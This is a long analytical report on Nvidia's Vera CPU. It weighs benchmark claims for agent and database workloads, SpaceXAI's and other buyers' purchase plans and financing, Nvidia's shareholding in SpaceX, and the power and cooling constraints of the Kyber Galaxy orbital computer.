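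| CPU | Container | Vera's lead | MicroVM | Vera's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | – | 58 ms | – |
| AMD Turin | 35 ms | 1.2 times | 87 ms | 1.5 times |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 1.8 times | 103 ms | 1.8 times |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 2.2 times | 122 ms | 2.1 times |

DeepInfra's *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026) reports a headline lead of 2.2 times for Vera over Sapphire Rapids, an Intel design from 2023. DeepInfra was open about the comparison and wrote that "fastest of all four" was the honest description. Coutand's summary of the test on Nvidia's blog wrongly gave 2.2 times as the lead over "the best x86 processor". The best x86 processor in the test was AMD's, and Vera's lead over it was 1.2 times in a container.

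The microVM result is more relevant to a company that runs strangers' code, because DeepInfra uses microVMs for its paying customers. In microVMs, Vera's lead over AMD rises to 1.5 times. The extra isolation multiplied AMD's time by 2.5 and Vera's by 2.0, so part of Vera's lead comes from running the isolation software better. DeepInfra considered that software a bigger source of delay than the CPU. Starting a new process took roughly 5 to 13.5 times as long in a microVM, depending on the chip, and cutting that delay could help agents more than a new processor would.

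DeepInfra also increased the number of agents until more than one response in a hundred took over six seconds. With 20 cores, Vera handled 256 agents, and the others generally handled 160, though Granite Rapids once reached 192. At best, Vera handled 1.6 times as many agents per core. A 128-core EPYC has 45% more cores than Vera, so if each chip's capacity rose in proportion to its core count, a whole Vera would handle only about 1.1 times as many agents as the EPYC. DeepInfra also tested a whole Vera, which handled at least 574 agents within the same limit, but gave no equivalent figure for the x86 chips.

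Using two threads per core raised Vera's output by 20.5% at high load. DeepInfra attributed the gain to the second thread handling the virtual machines' housekeeping tasks, much as Nvidia had suggested. DeepInfra received early access to Vera and plans to build on Vera Rubin, so it has an interest in the chip's success. It also published enough detail for readers to see how it got its main figure.

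Perplexity, an AI search company, gave less detail about its tests. Nvidia wrote that Perplexity's agents finished copying a software project into a sandbox and running the project's tests 1.5 times as fast on Vera. When many sandboxes were started at once, they started up to 1.9 times as fast. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the work as early testing and reported that the baseline was Perplexity's existing production servers. The results therefore include any gain from replacing existing machines, and new x86 servers might also have been faster. The Next Web's *Perplexity signs up for Nvidia’s Vera CPU* reported that Perplexity plans to run its agents on Vera.

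Coutand cited a result from Daytona, the sandbox company, that showed a much larger difference. Daytona started 1,000 sandboxes in 10.8 seconds on Vera and, apparently for the same job, in 88.4 seconds on x86. Vera was more than eight times as fast, a far larger gap than other testers have found in core speed. Something other than core speed probably slowed the x86 server, such as its disk, memory or request queuing. Operators care about such delays whatever the cause, but they may be able to remove some of them without changing the CPU.

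Daytona also completed 12.7 jobs a second with 2,000 sandboxes running on Vera, so each job took about 157 seconds on average (2,000 divided by 12.7). This shows that Vera keeps working when heavily shared, but it doesn't show whether Vera is faster than x86 chips, because there is no matching figure for them.

In Modal's test, Vera had up to twice the sandbox throughput per core, and Coutand wrote that its lead grew under heavy load. That fits Nvidia's argument that its cores stay fast when all of them are busy. Vera has fewer cores than a 128-core chip, so twice the throughput per core would be 1.4 times the throughput per chip.

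### Tests by database companies

Agents often search databases, and five data software companies have tested Vera with their products. Coutand cited ClickHouse and DuckLabs, the company behind the DuckDB database. Starburst, Kinetica and Redpanda published their own posts.

| Company | Compared with | Result for Vera |
|---|---|---|
| ClickHouse | Other servers on its public ClickBench ranking | First place |
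| DuckLabs | Intel Xeon 6 | About 1.5 times the median performance |
| Starburst | Intel Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5 | About 3 times the Xeon's query throughput |
| Kinetica | 96-core AMD EPYC 9655P | About 2.6 times as fast |
| Redpanda | AMD EPYC Turin | Delays up to 5.5 times shorter |

Some of these leads are larger than any in the agent tests. Analytical databases read through huge tables, so they are the kind of program most likely to benefit from Vera's memory bandwidth. Redpanda's software passes streams of messages between programs. Its best figure is for delay, and one slow moment on the rival chip can make that ratio very large.

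Starburst compared 176 Vera cores with 176 virtual CPUs on the Xeon. Cloud companies normally count each thread of an Intel chip as one virtual CPU, so the Xeon server probably had 88 physical cores. This difference could account for half of Vera's apparent advantage. Starburst also calculated how much CPU time each query used. By this measure, Vera was up to 1.85 times as efficient as the Xeon but only comparable with AMD's Zen 5, the core in Turin chips, according to Plushcap's *Starburst Enterprise Intelligence Platform on NVIDIA Vera*.

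Kinetica tested a Vera board that Nvidia had not yet put on sale, using a benchmark Kinetica wrote. Vera won all 51 measurements. ServeTheHome called Redpanda's results "third-party (ish)" because Nvidia had supplied the early hardware, and that description also fits most of the other customer tests. These companies ran real software, but they had little reason to publish a disappointing result.

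### Moving software from x86 to Arm

Buyers get these speeds only if their software runs on Arm, and much of it already does. Phoronix ran all its May tests on a standard Linux kernel, without special drivers, and Larabel praised Vera's open-source support. ClickHouse took first place with its standard binary, which it had not tuned for Vera.

The online shop's Python code would run on Vera unchanged, and so would any common database that already has an Arm version. The sandbox image may not, because it usually contains programs compiled for one instruction set. The shop would then have to build a second image for Arm. Most popular Python packages with compiled parts are available for both x86 and Arm. An old payment library that its supplier distributes only for x86 would be harder to move. The shop would need an Arm version from the supplier, or software that translates x86 instructions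 as the program runs, which usually makes the program slower.

A program that runs on Arm may still run below its best speed if its developers spent years tuning the x86 version by hand and much less time on the Arm one. Moore and colleagues used the same compiler and open-source mathematical libraries on all their chips, and those libraries had no version made for Vera. They expect that this slowed Vera in CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials and spends much of its time multiplying matrices. The Xeon ran CASTEP about 1.6 times as fast as Vera did.

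At the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, Nvidia said that tuning could make software up to 39% faster on Vera. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*, reported that old code also speeds up without changes. Both statements are plausible, but in making the first, Nvidia partly admitted that existing software does not use the chip's full performance. The 39% is a maximum, and even if GROMACS gained that much, the Xeon would still run it about 1.2 times as fast as Vera.

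Tuning helps x86 chips too. In the Bristol miniBUDE tests, the compiler chose instructions that used only half the width of the Xeon's vector units, which slowed the chip considerably. AMD's specialised compilers give higher SPECrate scores than the general one Nvidia used. Adding 39% to Vera's results without adjusting its rivals' would therefore be misleading.

SpaceXAI is in a better position than most buyers because it controls its orchestration software and training environments, and runs them on so many processors that a small gain would justify months of engineering. It has less control over the software that Grok's users ask an agent to work on.

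### What a fair test would need

Almost every public test of Vera compares it with x86 chips from 2024 or earlier. SpaceXAI and other buyers in late 2026 can choose AMD's Venice. The Bristol team named Venice and Intel's upcoming Diamond Rapids as the next chips to compare with Vera. Nvidia estimates that Vera delivers up to 1.5 times Venice's performance per core on four SPEC programs it considers relevant to agents. If Nvidia meant the 256-core Venice, that chip would still do about 1.9 times as much of this work as Vera. AMD claims that its 96-core Venice is faster per core than Vera on the full SPEC suite.

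A fair test would include both versions of Venice, because AMD sells one for fast cores and the other for capacity. It would also use real agents. The tester could record a model's replies during several hundred coding, web research and document search tasks, then replay them on each chip at the original pace, as DeepInfra did with its own agent. Each chip would run software built for its instruction set, with the best libraries its maker offers. The disks, network and sandbox software would have to be the same for every chip, or a result like Daytona's would be impossible to interpret.

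The tester would then fill the whole processor, since a test on 20 cores doesn't show the advantage of having 256. Starting with one agent and adding more would show how the time per task changes as the server gets busier. The results should include the slowest tasks as well as the typical ones, because the slowest attempts hold up synchronous training. Developers could use the results to work out how many agents each chip can serve before people wait too long.

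Power would have to be measured for the whole server, at the wall socket, while the agents run. Dividing the energy used by the number of finished tasks would give a figure that can be compared between a few fast cores and many slower ones.

The last requirement is a price, which Nvidia has not published for Vera. Suppose one server completes 20% more tasks than another but costs 40% more. It could be a poor purchase for a company with spare power but still the better choice if the company has run out of electricity.

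## How much SpaceXAI has committed to, and who pays

Nvidia and SpaceXAI have not disclosed a price or quantity for the Vera deal, so outsiders cannot work out its size. SpaceXAI received a Vera system to test in May 2026, and by August it planned to use the chip for its agents. As of early December, neither company appears to have confirmed that standalone Veras are running in a SpaceXAI data centre.

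### From a test system to a plan

According to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Hand-Delivers First Vera CPUs to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle*, Ian Buck delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on a Friday in mid-May, and to Oracle the following Monday. The systems were almost certainly single servers, though Mujtaba called them racks, which would mean 256 CPUs each. In Nvidia's own account, Buck took out a screwdriver at OpenAI's offices and removed the system's lid. At SpaceXAI, Musk asked him about the cores, the memory layout and the cooling.

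Nvidia wrote in its May post that SpaceXAI "is evaluating" Vera. By 24 August, the wording was "will deploy" in the press release and the softer "plans to deploy" in Nvidia's running blog from Hot Chips. Nvidia updated the May post three days later but left "is evaluating" in place, perhaps by oversight. The wording is consistent with SpaceXAI having chosen the chip but not yet installed it in quantity.

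SpaceX's strongest statement came three weeks before the announcement, when Musk told investors on 4 August that "we've decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA", according to the call transcript published by SpaceX (2026). He was talking about AI computers and praised the Vera Rubin design, but he did not say that SpaceX would stop buying x86 servers for other work. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "our understanding with Nvidia" was that SpaceX would get a very significant percentage of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. Signed orders may back that understanding, but Musk did not mention any.

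Nvidia announced on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, which removes one reason for SpaceXAI to wait. The announcement doesn't show that SpaceXAI has received any of the racks, and an NVL72 would not count as a standalone deployment.

SpaceXAI could keep its promise to "deploy" Vera CPUs by buying a few hundred or tens of thousands. If it gave Nvidia's Vera CPU Racks 1% of a two-gigawatt fleet, they would have 20 megawatts. At AMD's estimate of 185 kilowatts per rack, that would power 108 racks with about 27,700 CPUs. If each Vera cost as much as AMD's top EPYC, the processors would cost about $410 million, excluding memory and the rest of the rack. SpaceX spent forty times that on AI infrastructure in the third quarter alone, so SpaceXAI could buy that many without the purchase standing out in its accounts.

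### What other buyers have announced

Oracle has the largest public plan. Karan Batta, who leads product management for its cloud business, said it would deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Veras starting in 2026. Standalone Vera went on general sale in Oracle's cloud in October (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*).

Oracle's plan dates from May, three months before SpaceXAI's announcement. That seems to contradict the claim by Tom's Hardware that SpaceXAI was the second hyperscaler, or operator of very large data centres, to commit to Vera outside full Vera Rubin racks, after Meta. In defence of the claim, Oracle's number may include the host CPUs in NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 36 Veras, so 200,000 would fill about 5,600 racks, which is possible for a company of Oracle's size. But Nvidia had also named 13 companies in June that planned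 to deploy Vera in their clouds, including Oracle, CoreWeave and ByteDance. SpaceXAI may be second among very large companies that want standalone Veras mainly for their own use, but it is not second among all large buyers, and Oracle is well ahead of it in getting the chips into service.

Meta announced its plan earlier but is moving more slowly. It confirmed in February that it would run servers containing only Grace CPUs in production, with Vera to follow as soon as 2027.

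Los Alamos National Laboratory has given the most exact numbers. Besides the 2,300 standalone Veras in its Mission supercomputer, it plans about 1,150 in a second machine, Veritas, according to Nvidia. Together they would fill 13 to 14 of Nvidia's CPU racks, though the laboratory is using HPE servers. One reason the laboratory gave for choosing Vera is that it ran the laboratory's research agent, URSA, seven times as fast as the CPUs in Crossroads, the x86 supercomputer that Mission will replace. Any new chip would compare well with a machine due for retirement, but SpaceXAI has not published any tests.

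| Buyer | Announced plan | Number of Veras | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Rent them out through its cloud | "Hundreds of thousands", possibly including host CPUs | Standalone Vera on sale since October 2026 |
| Meta | Standalone servers, after Grace | Not disclosed | Vera as soon as 2027 |
| Los Alamos | Two supercomputers | About 3,450 standalone | Mission due to operate in 2027 |
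| Amazon Web Services | Bring Vera to its cloud | Not disclosed | First server delivered in August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Run agent applications | Not disclosed | Test system delivered in May 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No purchase announced at delivery | Not disclosed | First systems delivered in May 2026 |

Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, called Vera "a promising part of the ecosystem" when he received his company's system. SpaceXAI has gone further than this polite interest by letting Nvidia announce a deployment. Amazon's interest is more surprising, because it designs its own Arm server CPU, Graviton.

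Oracle, Nvidia's biggest declared Vera customer, is also buying Intel CPUs for the same generation of GPUs. The original headline of Roach's article mentions a further expansion at Oracle, with clusters of Rubin GPUs attached to hosts that each have two Intel Xeon 6 processors. SpaceXAI could likewise keep buying x86 CPUs without breaking any promise in the August release.

### Grok, Cursor and training

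SpaceXAI could use Vera to run its customers' agents or to train its own models. Running customers' agents became more important when SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The purchase seems to have closed by the end of September, since Gerut listed it among the causes of SpaceX's third-quarter growth in AI revenue.

Not all use of Cursor creates work for SpaceXAI's CPUs. When a programmer uses it on a laptop, the model runs in a data centre, but the laptop usually searches the files and runs the tests. In that case, Vera would not shorten the online shop's 40-second test run. Cursor also offers cloud agents, which work in virtual machines while the programmer does something else. SpaceXAI could move these jobs to Vera. The number of CPUs it needs depends on how many customers use cloud agents, a figure SpaceXAI has not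 published.

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in August that Grok's token consumption tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July. This is only indirect evidence that SpaceXAI needs more CPUs, because token consumption measures GPU work, and a long conversation can use many thousands of tokens without a single tool call.

The case for Vera is more specific for training, because SpaceXAI had that use in mind when it tested the chip in May. Musk said that SpaceX would train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years, and that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". Engineering problems suit reinforcement learning when software can check the answer, for instance by simulating a redesigned valve and measuring the flow through it. These checks run on CPUs or, in many physics programs, on GPUs.

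Grok 5 probably came too early to depend on Vera. SpaceX wrote in its May share prospectus that it was already training the model at its newest data centre (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk wanted to release it before the end of 2026. If SpaceXAI installs standalone Veras in large numbers in 2027, the models after Grok 5 will benefit most.

### Colossus and Colossus II

Most of SpaceXAI's computers are in two complexes around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI considered Colossus II the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. SpaceX reports the capacity of its whole fleet as "nameplate" power, the most the installed equipment is rated to draw.

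| Date | Nameplate capacity |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| End of 2026, SpaceX's forecast | More than 2 GW |
| End of 2027, Musk's forecast | Closer to 10 GW than to 5 |

Musk's forecast for 2027 would require SpaceX to add around six to eight gigawatts in a single year, compared with the one gigawatt it added in the year to June 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported a still larger target of up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, with about 15 as the more realistic outcome. The two targets may be compatible, because an operator can build power and cooling before it has the chips to use them. They show why Nvidia could write "toward gigawatts" in August without giving a number.

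Power has also been the most disputed part of the build-out. xAI ran gas turbines at the first Colossus site without air permits, arguing that temporary units did not need them. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which had counted 35 turbines on the site, gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines that July. For Colossus II, the company placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where residents and environmental groups also objected, citing noise and air pollution.

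Standalone Veras would add little to this demand. The 108 racks in the earlier example would use 1% of the power, and SpaceXAI would need some kind of CPU for its agents anyway. But a late permit or grid connection would delay everything in the building, including the CPUs.

### Anthropic and Google as tenants

Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX in Colossus and Colossus II. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion in further payments at any time.

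Google signed in June, a month after Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. It agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total.

Together the two contracts have a headline value of around $75 billion. SiliconANGLE reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter. That figure probably excludes most of the revenue that customers can still cancel. SpaceX also told investors it had signed another $6.7 billion of business in the first weeks of the third quarter, for six months of computing starting in October.

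The published terms of Anthropic's agreement include a price but not the number of chips, so it is less clear how much of the fleet the tenants occupy. Google's price works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month. At that rate, Anthropic's fee would pay for roughly 150,000 GPUs. If each GPU needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the two tenants would use about half a gigawatt, a quarter of the capacity SpaceX expects to have by the end of 2026. The true share could be much higher, since Anthropic may be paying less per chip for older GPUs.

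Tenants matter more to revenue than this estimate suggests. If Anthropic paid its full fee from July to September, it supplied $3.75 billion, or about half, of the AI segment's $7.56 billion in revenue. The rest came from Grok, X, Cursor and cloud customers other than Anthropic.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic or Google will use SpaceXAI's standalone Veras. Nvidia wrote in August that the chips were for SpaceXAI's own agent applications, and the known terms of Google's contract are stated in GPUs. A tenant that rents a Vera Rubin NVL72 will get the Veras inside it, but it might also want standalone CPUs in the same building, particularly for reinforcement learning. Anthropic already has a Vera system it could use to test whether they would help. SpaceX would have a good commercial reason to rent out standalone CPUs, and it could prepare by buying more Veras than Grok needs.

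### Where the money comes from

SpaceX spent about $15.8 billion on AI computing infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the third it spent $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment's revenue over those six months was about $10.1 billion, so tenants and subscribers could not have paid for the expansion even if running the data centres had cost nothing.

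Investors made up the difference, starting with the roughly $85.7 billion after costs that SpaceX raised by selling shares to the public in June. It then sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of just under 5.9%, and used part of the proceeds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities. At the third quarter's total capital spending of $19.6 billion, that would last about five quarters without any income.

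Gerut reported that analysts expect SpaceX's yearly capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. If those forecasts are right, lenders will carry a growing part of the risk that tenants leave.

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said on the August call that new computing equipment was earning back its cost in less than a year. Google's contract makes this easier to believe, because it brings in about $100,000 per GPU per year. SpaceX would recover its money within a year if a GPU and its share of the building, power equipment and running costs came to less than that. But Johnsen's figure reflects mid-2026 prices, when computing capacity was scarce. Data-centre equipment has to earn money for several years, and a tenant with a 90-day exit can ask for a lower price as soon as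 supply improves.

SpaceXAI has also used financing tied to Nvidia's chips. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan by xAI to raise about $20 billion through a separate company, which would buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion. Such a structure keeps the purchase partly off the chip user's books and gives lenders a claim on the chips if the user stops paying rent. No similar arrangement for Vera CPUs appears to be public, and SpaceX would hardly need one for an order of the likely size.

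### Nvidia's shares in SpaceX

Nvidia owns part of SpaceX, its customer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a regulatory filing listed about 122.8 million SpaceX shares, worth nearly $21 billion on 30 June 2026. That value applies only to that day because it changes with SpaceX's share price, which fell 11% after the company's first earnings report as a public company.

Nvidia invested $10 billion in xAI in January, as part of a $20 billion funding round, according to TechSpot. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, so Nvidia became a SpaceX shareholder. Nvidia had to disclose the holding after SpaceX listed in June, because US rules require large investors to report their listed American shares. On paper, the investment had roughly doubled in value in half a year.

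Nvidia held 130.5 million SpaceX shares on 30 September, 7.7 million more than in June, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). The extra shares may have come from the Cursor takeover. Nvidia had invested in Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in 2025 and would have received SpaceX shares if SpaceX paid for the company with them. This is a guess, because filings of this type list holdings but not how they were acquired.

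Over the same three months, Nvidia cut its holding in Intel by a quarter, to 161.1 million shares. Beren (2026), in *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia's Largest Holding*, noted that SpaceX, a customer, had thereby overtaken Intel, a rival, as Nvidia's largest disclosed holding. Through its remaining Intel shares, Nvidia still profits a little when Intel sells a Xeon in place of a Vera.

### What Vera earns for Nvidia

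Nvidia's accounts make it hard to judge how well Vera sells on its own, because they group CPUs with GPUs and networking under data-centre products. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August and $115.8 billion in November. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the November figure.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the closest public number, $20 billion for Vera Rubin in its first quarter of sales. This is revenue from the whole platform, in which the GPUs are by far the most expensive part. It does not measure CPU revenue or show that customers prefer Vera to EPYC or Xeon, since every NVL72 includes Vera. Mujtaba wrote in May that Nvidia expected standalone Vera to become another multi-billion-dollar business. Even $5 billion a year would be about 1% of Nvidia's sales at the November rate.

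SpaceX is a much more important customer for GPUs. If all of its third-quarter AI spending had gone to Nvidia, it would have equalled 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the nearest matching quarter. The real share was lower, because SpaceX also pays for buildings, turbines and cooling.

### The charge of circular deals

Critics of the AI boom argue that some of this demand is circular, because a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. They say these sales make both companies look healthier than they are. Nvidia and SpaceXAI fit this description. So does a longer loop that includes Anthropic. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which pays SpaceX for computing, and SpaceX buys more hardware from Nvidia.

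TechSpot wrote that Nvidia had bought into companies "because it needed them to succeed". If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could sell less to SpaceX just as its SpaceX shares lost value. Nvidia's exposure to its business partners goes well beyond shares, and Shilov put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

Nvidia has rejected the charge. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it wrote that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it invests in raise most of their money from others. The second argument holds up well for SpaceX, because Nvidia's money could not have created most of SpaceX's demand for chips. The $10 billion that Nvidia put into xAI is less than a third of what SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure from April to September 2026, and about a ninth of what SpaceX raised by selling shares that June.

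SpaceX says, in effect, that its computers are full. Johnsen told investors that he expected demand for computing to keep exceeding supply, and that each new cloud agreement had better terms than the last. This is a reasonable response to concerns about idle hardware, but it is less persuasive about where the customers' money comes from, because Anthropic also depends partly on investors. The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that the build-out needs customers outside the technology industry, EconoTimes reported. In its filing for the quarter, SpaceX did not identify its customers' industries or disclose how much revenue came from outside technology.

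The standalone Vera purchase is too small to matter much to this argument, but Nvidia's stake in SpaceXAI does affect how much weight other buyers should give to SpaceXAI's choice. SpaceXAI also wants a large share of Nvidia's scarce GPUs in 2027 and agreed to appear in its press release. It may well have picked Vera because the tests in May went well, but a bank or cloud company without these ties would learn more from the test results than from the announcement.

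## Whether the same hardware can work in orbit

The plan for the first Starmind satellite, with its adapted NVL72 rack, was the least developed of the three in Nvidia's August release. Nvidia acknowledged that power, heat, bandwidth and reliability impose "dramatically different constraints" in orbit.

The same day, Musk promised on X "launch to orbit in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028", according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*. Techstrong IT also described the date as earlier than SpaceX's previous timetable, which pointed to 2028. But Notebookcheck had reported before the announcement that the first prototypes would fly in early 2027. Both reports can be right if the prototypes were to carry a different computer. Otherwise, the launch has slipped by most of a year.

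Tesla North (2026) reported that SpaceX plans to build the satellites at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas, where production should begin by the end of 2027. SpaceX could assemble the first few elsewhere, but reaching "significant scale" in 2028 would require high output from the factory within months of its opening. Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* said that Musk's timelines "don't always hold up to reality", so the fourth quarter of 2027 is best read as a target.

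### Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia presented the orbital computer on 1 December at its GTC conference in Washington, D.C., under the name Kyber Galaxy. It has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs as the rack on the ground. The design has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), which allows two Veras and four GPUs per compute blade. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) lists 32 CPUs, which is probably a mistake because 32 would not divide evenly among 18 blades.

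In the ground rack, a spine of cables links the GPUs. Kyber Galaxy replaces the cables with a midplane, a circuit board that connects the blades directly. This saves space and removes cables that could work loose during launch. Nvidia also chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum, and designed the electronics to tolerate radiation and to recover when a particle flips a bit.

In a technical post, Nvidia (2026) set targets of one third of the ground system's mass and volume. Ian Buck put the weight at about half a metric ton, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this included the radiators and solar arrays. It almost certainly does not, since Nvidia supplies the computer and partners supply the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch, according to its product page. The one-third figure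 therefore excludes most of the equipment that distinguishes a satellite from a server room.

Nvidia advertises up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a low-precision number format. This is a theoretical peak, and a satellite's electricity supply and cooling determine how much of it the satellite can sustain. Nvidia has not disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy uses.

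AI1, the satellite design that SpaceX unveiled in June, is the best available guide to whether the hardware can work in orbit. According to TechSpot (2026), it is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its solar panels open, and it supplies its computer with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The compute section is interchangeable, so the satellite can presumably carry Kyber Galaxy.

AI1 may have little power to spare for the same hardware. Musk compared its power to that of a previous-generation Nvidia GB300 rack, which is rated at 140 kilowatts. Kyber Galaxy's 36 Vera CPUs would use 9 to 16 kilowatts, depending on their power setting. At AI1's average power, this leaves at most about 1.5 kilowatts for each GPU, before counting the switches. If a Rubin GPU needs more than that at full speed, the orbital system will usually run slower than the same chips on the ground.

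### The case for leaving the ground

Supporters first point to the sunlight available in orbit. SpaceX can place satellites in orbits that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. The panels on AI1 would therefore work nearly all the time, while a solar farm in a sunny place on Earth averages only about a quarter of its peak output over a year because of night, clouds and the angle of the Sun. Quartz (2026) reported that AI1's panels are rated at 150 kilowatts in total and 250 watts per square metre, which implies an area of about 600 square metres.

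Satellites also avoid the local disputes that data centres cause. Notebookcheck reported that SpaceX lists the absence of zoning permits among Starmind's advantages, which it has reason to value after the arguments over gas turbines around Memphis. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital computing start-up Starcloud, said in an April interview carried by Michigan Public (2026) that companies were running out of places to build power plants and that within six months "they'll just be leaving chips in warehouses". That was too pessimistic about SpaceX. Although power is scarce, large operators are still finding it, and SpaceX went on adding capacity on the ground.

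Nvidia's own argument is that token use has grown more than 35-fold this year and that agents will need more capacity than can easily be provided on the ground. Growth on that scale would explain why companies want more computers, but not why orbit would be the cheapest place to put them.

Musk expects launch costs to determine whether the same hardware can work in orbit. "The most economically compelling place to put compute will be space," he said in Nvidia's December release, and he tied the forecast to full reuse of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. He has also argued that the satellites are fairly simple to make. In remarks quoted by the Miami Herald, he described one as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, and said it was easier to build than a Starlink internet satellite.

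### Cooling by radiation alone

Nearly all the electricity that enters a processor turns into heat. On the ground, a cooling system passes that heat to the air or water. A satellite in orbit is surrounded by vacuum, so it has to pump liquid from its chips to large panels, which give off the heat as infrared light.

Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* identified cooling, ahead of launch capacity, as the likely bottleneck for Starmind. Forrester argued that radiators for megawatts of heat would be far larger than anything on today's satellites, adding mass and making collisions more likely. Cefalo (2026), in *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor*, wrote that in almost every spacecraft programme somebody "finally asks where the heat is supposed to go". Angeris (2026) had the same worry but, after working through the physics in *Cooling in space*, concluded that cooling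 was "definitely doable".

The calculation uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's heat output that the surface emits. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvin, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square metre, so a load of 100 kilowatts needs about 160 square metres. A flat panel can radiate from both faces, so it needs to be only half that size.

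| Heat to shed | Radiating surface at 60 °C | Panel size if both faces radiate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 159 m² | 80 m² |
| 120 kW, AI1's average | 191 m² | 95 m² |
| 150 kW, AI1's peak | 239 m² | 119 m² |

AI1 has a radiator of 110 square metres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026). The figure makes sense if it is the size of a panel that radiates from both faces, which would shed about 138 kilowatts at 60 °C and the 150-kilowatt peak at about 67 °C. If 110 square metres were the whole radiating surface, the radiator would have to reach about 109 °C to shed even the average load, and processors normally slow down or switch off before they get that hot.

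These figures leave out the heat that the radiator absorbs. Direct sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and even a white surface that absorbs a fifth of it would take in about 270. SpaceX can mostly avoid this by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun. The Earth also gives off infrared light, about 240 watts per square metre on average, which is harder to avoid. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, a radiator face pointing straight down would absorb roughly 180 watts per square metre. With one face pointing down, AI1's radiator would shed about 119 kilowatts at 60 °C, almost exactly the satellite's average load. Turning the panel edge-on to the Earth as well would recover some of the loss.

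So a satellite of this size is physically possible, but with little margin. The radiator also has to remove heat from the pumps and power electronics, and the chips have to run hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it. As GeekRadar pointed out, a satellite that can't shed enough heat would slow its GPUs even when it had plenty of electricity. Engineers can gain some margin by running the radiator hotter, since the heat it sheds rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 80 °C, shedding 100 kilowatts takes only about 126 square metres of radiating surface.

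SpaceX avoids Forrester's megawatt radiators by spreading the work over many satellites, but this does not reduce the total radiator area. A gigawatt of computing at 120 kilowatts per satellite would take about 8,300 satellites, with nearly a square kilometre of radiator panels in total.

### Mass and cost

SpaceX claims about 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1. If that covers the whole satellite at peak power, AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons. Kyber Galaxy would weigh half a ton, leaving 1.6 tons for 600 square metres of solar panels, 110 square metres of radiator, and everything else. That is about 2.3 kilograms per square metre of panel and radiator, even if the structure, engines and communications weighed nothing. Such a light design may be possible, but nobody has flown a satellite like it.

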